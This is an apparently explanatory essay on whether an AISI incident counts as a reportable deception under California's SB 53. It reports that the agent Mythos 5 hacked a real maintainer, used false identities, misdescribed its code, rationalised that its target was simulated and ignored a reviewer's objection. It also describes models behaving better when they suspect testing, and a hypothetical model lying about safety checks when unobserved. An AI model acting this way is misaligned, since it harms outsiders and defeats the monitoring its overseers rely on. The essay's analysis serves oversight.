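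Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, but AISI had not told it to avoid deception either, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In some runs, an error in the instructions ruled out the intended solution, which may have pushed the model toward worse methods. But agents also misbehaved in runs without that error.

Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it may have thought they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

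### What happened when AISI replayed the attack

AISI (2026) addressed that question in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It uses "alignment" to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results.

The researchers went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task works partly from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into that summary, each indicating either that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue on a simulated internet, running 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information.

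The additions did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, though AISI counts preparations as continuing. But when the researchers asked it directly, it said more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and harmful once about four additions were in place. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" cut the attacks to three in 25 replays.

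The researchers also asked the models whether the maintainer was real, and catalogued 15 kinds of poor reasons in their answers. Mythos 5 often answered that he was simulated. In 90 percent of its responses, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep in their projects. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

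All of these errors favored the conclusion that would let the model continue, whereas ordinary carelessness should sometimes produce errors in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favored conclusions that help complete a task, though they describe their evidence for that cause as indirect. Of the explanations above, the best fit is that the behavior is a product of training. An innocent mistake about the maintainer fits badly, and the replays show no evidence of a hidden goal beyond finishing the exercise.

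The replays were simulations, so a model that treated the maintainer as simulated was correct in this case. Järviniemi and colleagues believe this does not undermine their main findings about Mythos 5, but they left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it recognized the simulation too often.

They also built 100 other simulated hacking exercises to test whether the original run was unusual. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models did so in 1 percent or less.

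### Where AISI and Anthropic differ

Both organizations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer Claude models behaved much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the difference. AISI says it cannot tell why the newer models behaved better, because they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of the simulated exercises. If the newer models hold back only when they suspect a test, their good results are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

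Anthropic described the conduct as a severe form of dishonesty. It rated the incident about as serious as one from its own testing, although Mythos 5 had at least tried permitted methods first. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed the summer's incidents on poor operational security and on two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

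The company had also offered a milder explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. That explanation is more plausible for the incidents in Anthropic's own testing, where Anthropic reported that the models had wrongly been told they had no internet access. It is less plausible for AISI's testing, because AISI had provided access on purpose.

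AISI doubted that training explained the improvement, while the employer credited the training, so it seems an employee could reasonably hold either view. Neither view is enough for a protected report, though, because SB 53 protects reports of violations and dangers, not opinions about why a model improved.

### SB 53's deception clause

SB 53 gives employees no separate right to report a critical safety incident, but they may report a developer's failure to tell the state about one. The deception clause matters to employees mainly for that reason. The clause sets five conditions, and any conclusion about whether the AISI incident met them is an inference from the published facts.

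| Condition | Met? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses deceptive techniques | Yes | It invented identities and misdescribed its code |
| It uses them against its developer | Probably not | It deceived outsiders |
| It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Probably not | Anthropic's filters were already off |
| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | Probably | AISI was testing hacking ability |
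| The manner shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear | The attack was persistent but did no harm |

"Deceptive techniques" describes conduct, and SB 53 does not expressly require that the model intend to mislead anyone. An employee can therefore satisfy this condition without deciding whether the conduct came from a hidden goal or a bad habit. A false identity is a deceptive technique whatever the model believes about its target, although a developer might argue that a model cannot deceive someone it takes for a fictional character. The replays also weaken that argument, because Mythos 5 continued in situations where, if asked, it would say that a real person would be harmed.

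The requirement that the deception be "against the frontier developer" is the biggest obstacle. In the published accounts, Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer and other outsiders, not AISI. If it had deceived AISI, one could argue that this amounted to deceiving Anthropic, because the two work closely together. In some other runs, it repeatedly tried to guess the test computer's password. That comes closer to attacking a control, but guessing a password is not deception, and the computer belonged to AISI.

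A better argument is that a model's bad reasoning can defeat its developer's monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitoring system would probably have missed the behavior because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified. But the clause covers deception used *to* subvert monitoring, which suggests that subversion must be the purpose. If the false reasoning served to complete the task and misled the monitor only as a side effect, it would probably not count. This argument therefore raises the question of the model's goal, which the words "deceptive techniques" alone do not.

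AISI was running an evaluation, but it was measuring hacking ability and did not expect the deception. A developer could reply that AISI had removed the filters to see the worst the model could do, but if that were enough, the exception would cover nearly every serious test. The October replays are different because the researchers set them up to see whether the model would attack again. The exception would probably also cover simulations like those in which Anthropic (2026) looked for misconduct by models from six developers. The most careful experiments on deception may therefore never count as incidents, although an employee could still cite their results as grounds for her belief.

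The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to judge. Mythos 5 chose a real target without human direction and kept going after a reviewer objected, and SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a dangerous model behavior. However, the project had few downloads, a person stopped the attack, and the public does not have access to the model with its filters off. SB 53 also gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's risk assessment, reports that the misalignment rating had risen from "very low" to "low". But that rating covered several months and more than one model, so it cannot show how much risk this incident revealed.

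The incident probably does not qualify, chiefly because the model deceived people other than its developer. It would come much closer if Mythos 5 had been doing ordinary programming for Anthropic, had made an unauthorized change, and had described the change falsely to get it past the company's monitoring. Only the condition about catastrophic risk would then remain in serious doubt.

### A reasonable mistake about the incident

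An employee could be wrong that the AISI incident met the definition and still have reasonable cause to believe that it did. Much would depend on what she knew and when. Suppose an Anthropic engineer heard on July 30 only that Mythos 5 had deceived its "reviewers" during a British test. She might reasonably assume that they were overseeing the model for Anthropic. After AISI published its report on August 4, she could easily have learned that they were outsiders. Under the reasoning in *Korashi* and *Hall*, a court would expect a safety researcher to have read the report.

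She might instead have known the facts but misread the law, thinking that "the frontier developer" included outside testers. She would still need some evidence that Mythos 5 had deceived AISI. The theory about monitoring is easier to defend, especially since October, when AISI warned that motivated reasoning could make models harder to monitor. A court could reject that theory and still find it reasonable, because *Green* protects reasonably based suspicions and the clause is new. This is an inference, and the employer could fairly respond that the word "to" is clear.

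### METR's judgment of the risk

Even people with privileged access have trouble deciding how much deceptive behavior matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

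METR also found the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

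Two other METR reviews, both about the risk of AI automating research, reached similar conclusions. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low, but it found the company's evidence inadequate and relied partly on other evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

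It would probably be reasonable for an employee to believe that the risk is low but that the company has not shown this, since METR's reviewers believe much the same. But that belief may not be reportable, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments but does not require the assessments to persuade experts.

METR's review gives less support to an employee who believes that the risk is material, because doubts about the company's methods are not evidence that the risk exists. The review would support her more once the company had a much more capable model, because METR was reassured mainly by what the models it reviewed could not do.

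### Three reports about the same model

A hypothetical safety researcher works at a large frontier developer in California. The company's model has done 1,000 ordinary programming jobs. In half of them, the company happened to tell the model that a person would review its logs. The model falsely claimed to have run a safety check in five of those 500 jobs and in 25 of the 500 jobs without the notice. If the notice made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

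In its published risk report, the company rates the risk from misalignment as low and states that its monitoring catches 95 percent of known deceptive behavior. The researcher has seen an internal test in which the monitoring caught only 26 of 40 cases, or 65 percent. The executives received that result before they published the report.

She could report that the model is deceptive. The jobs were ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations does not apply, and the model made more false claims when it had no notice of a review. The developer's best reply is that the notice only made the model more careful. She could test that reply by checking whether notice also reduced errors that make the model's work look worse than it is, as more care should. If only the flattering errors became rarer, concealment would be the better explanation. Even then, her evidence of 30 false claims about safety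 checks would fall far short of showing a material risk of more than 50 deaths.

Her weakest option is to report that the risk is higher than the company says. The company's rating, "low," is not a number, so the company can deny that she disagrees with it. It can also cite outside reviewers who accepted its conclusion, and compare her to Sanders, who lost after objecting to a severity grade. Showing that the company's argument is poor would not show that the risk is high. She would do better to report a danger directly, without referring to the company's rating, because the test under SB 53 is whether a material risk exists, not whether it exceeds the published one. She would then need evidence of how false claims about safety checks could lead to a catastrophe.

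Her strongest report would be that the published statement is misleading. Based on the published figure, the monitoring should have missed two of the 40 cases, but it missed 14. She does not have to explain why the model makes false claims or estimate the chance of a disaster. Like Petitt, she would be reporting a present breach of a rule, in her case SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

The developer's best reply is that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Perhaps the 95 percent came from a much larger test, and the 40 cases were unusually difficult because engineers chose them to find weaknesses. If the company had told her this before she made her report, she would need grounds for doubting that explanation. A company that discloses its doubts is also harder to accuse. Anthropic's risk report, for example, lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more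 often than the company believes. SB 53 also lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets and security, but that would not excuse publishing a figure it knew to be wrong.

The company could also argue that the error was too small to matter. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a negative answer. An employee could easily have checked that error, but might have struggled to show that it was material, since METR still accepted the overall conclusion. The discrepancy is much larger when a monitoring system misses seven times as many cases as the published figure implies.

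The researcher has this option only because the company published a number. If the company had claimed only that its monitoring was "strong", she would have to argue over what that vague word means, as she would with a promise of "appropriate" testing.
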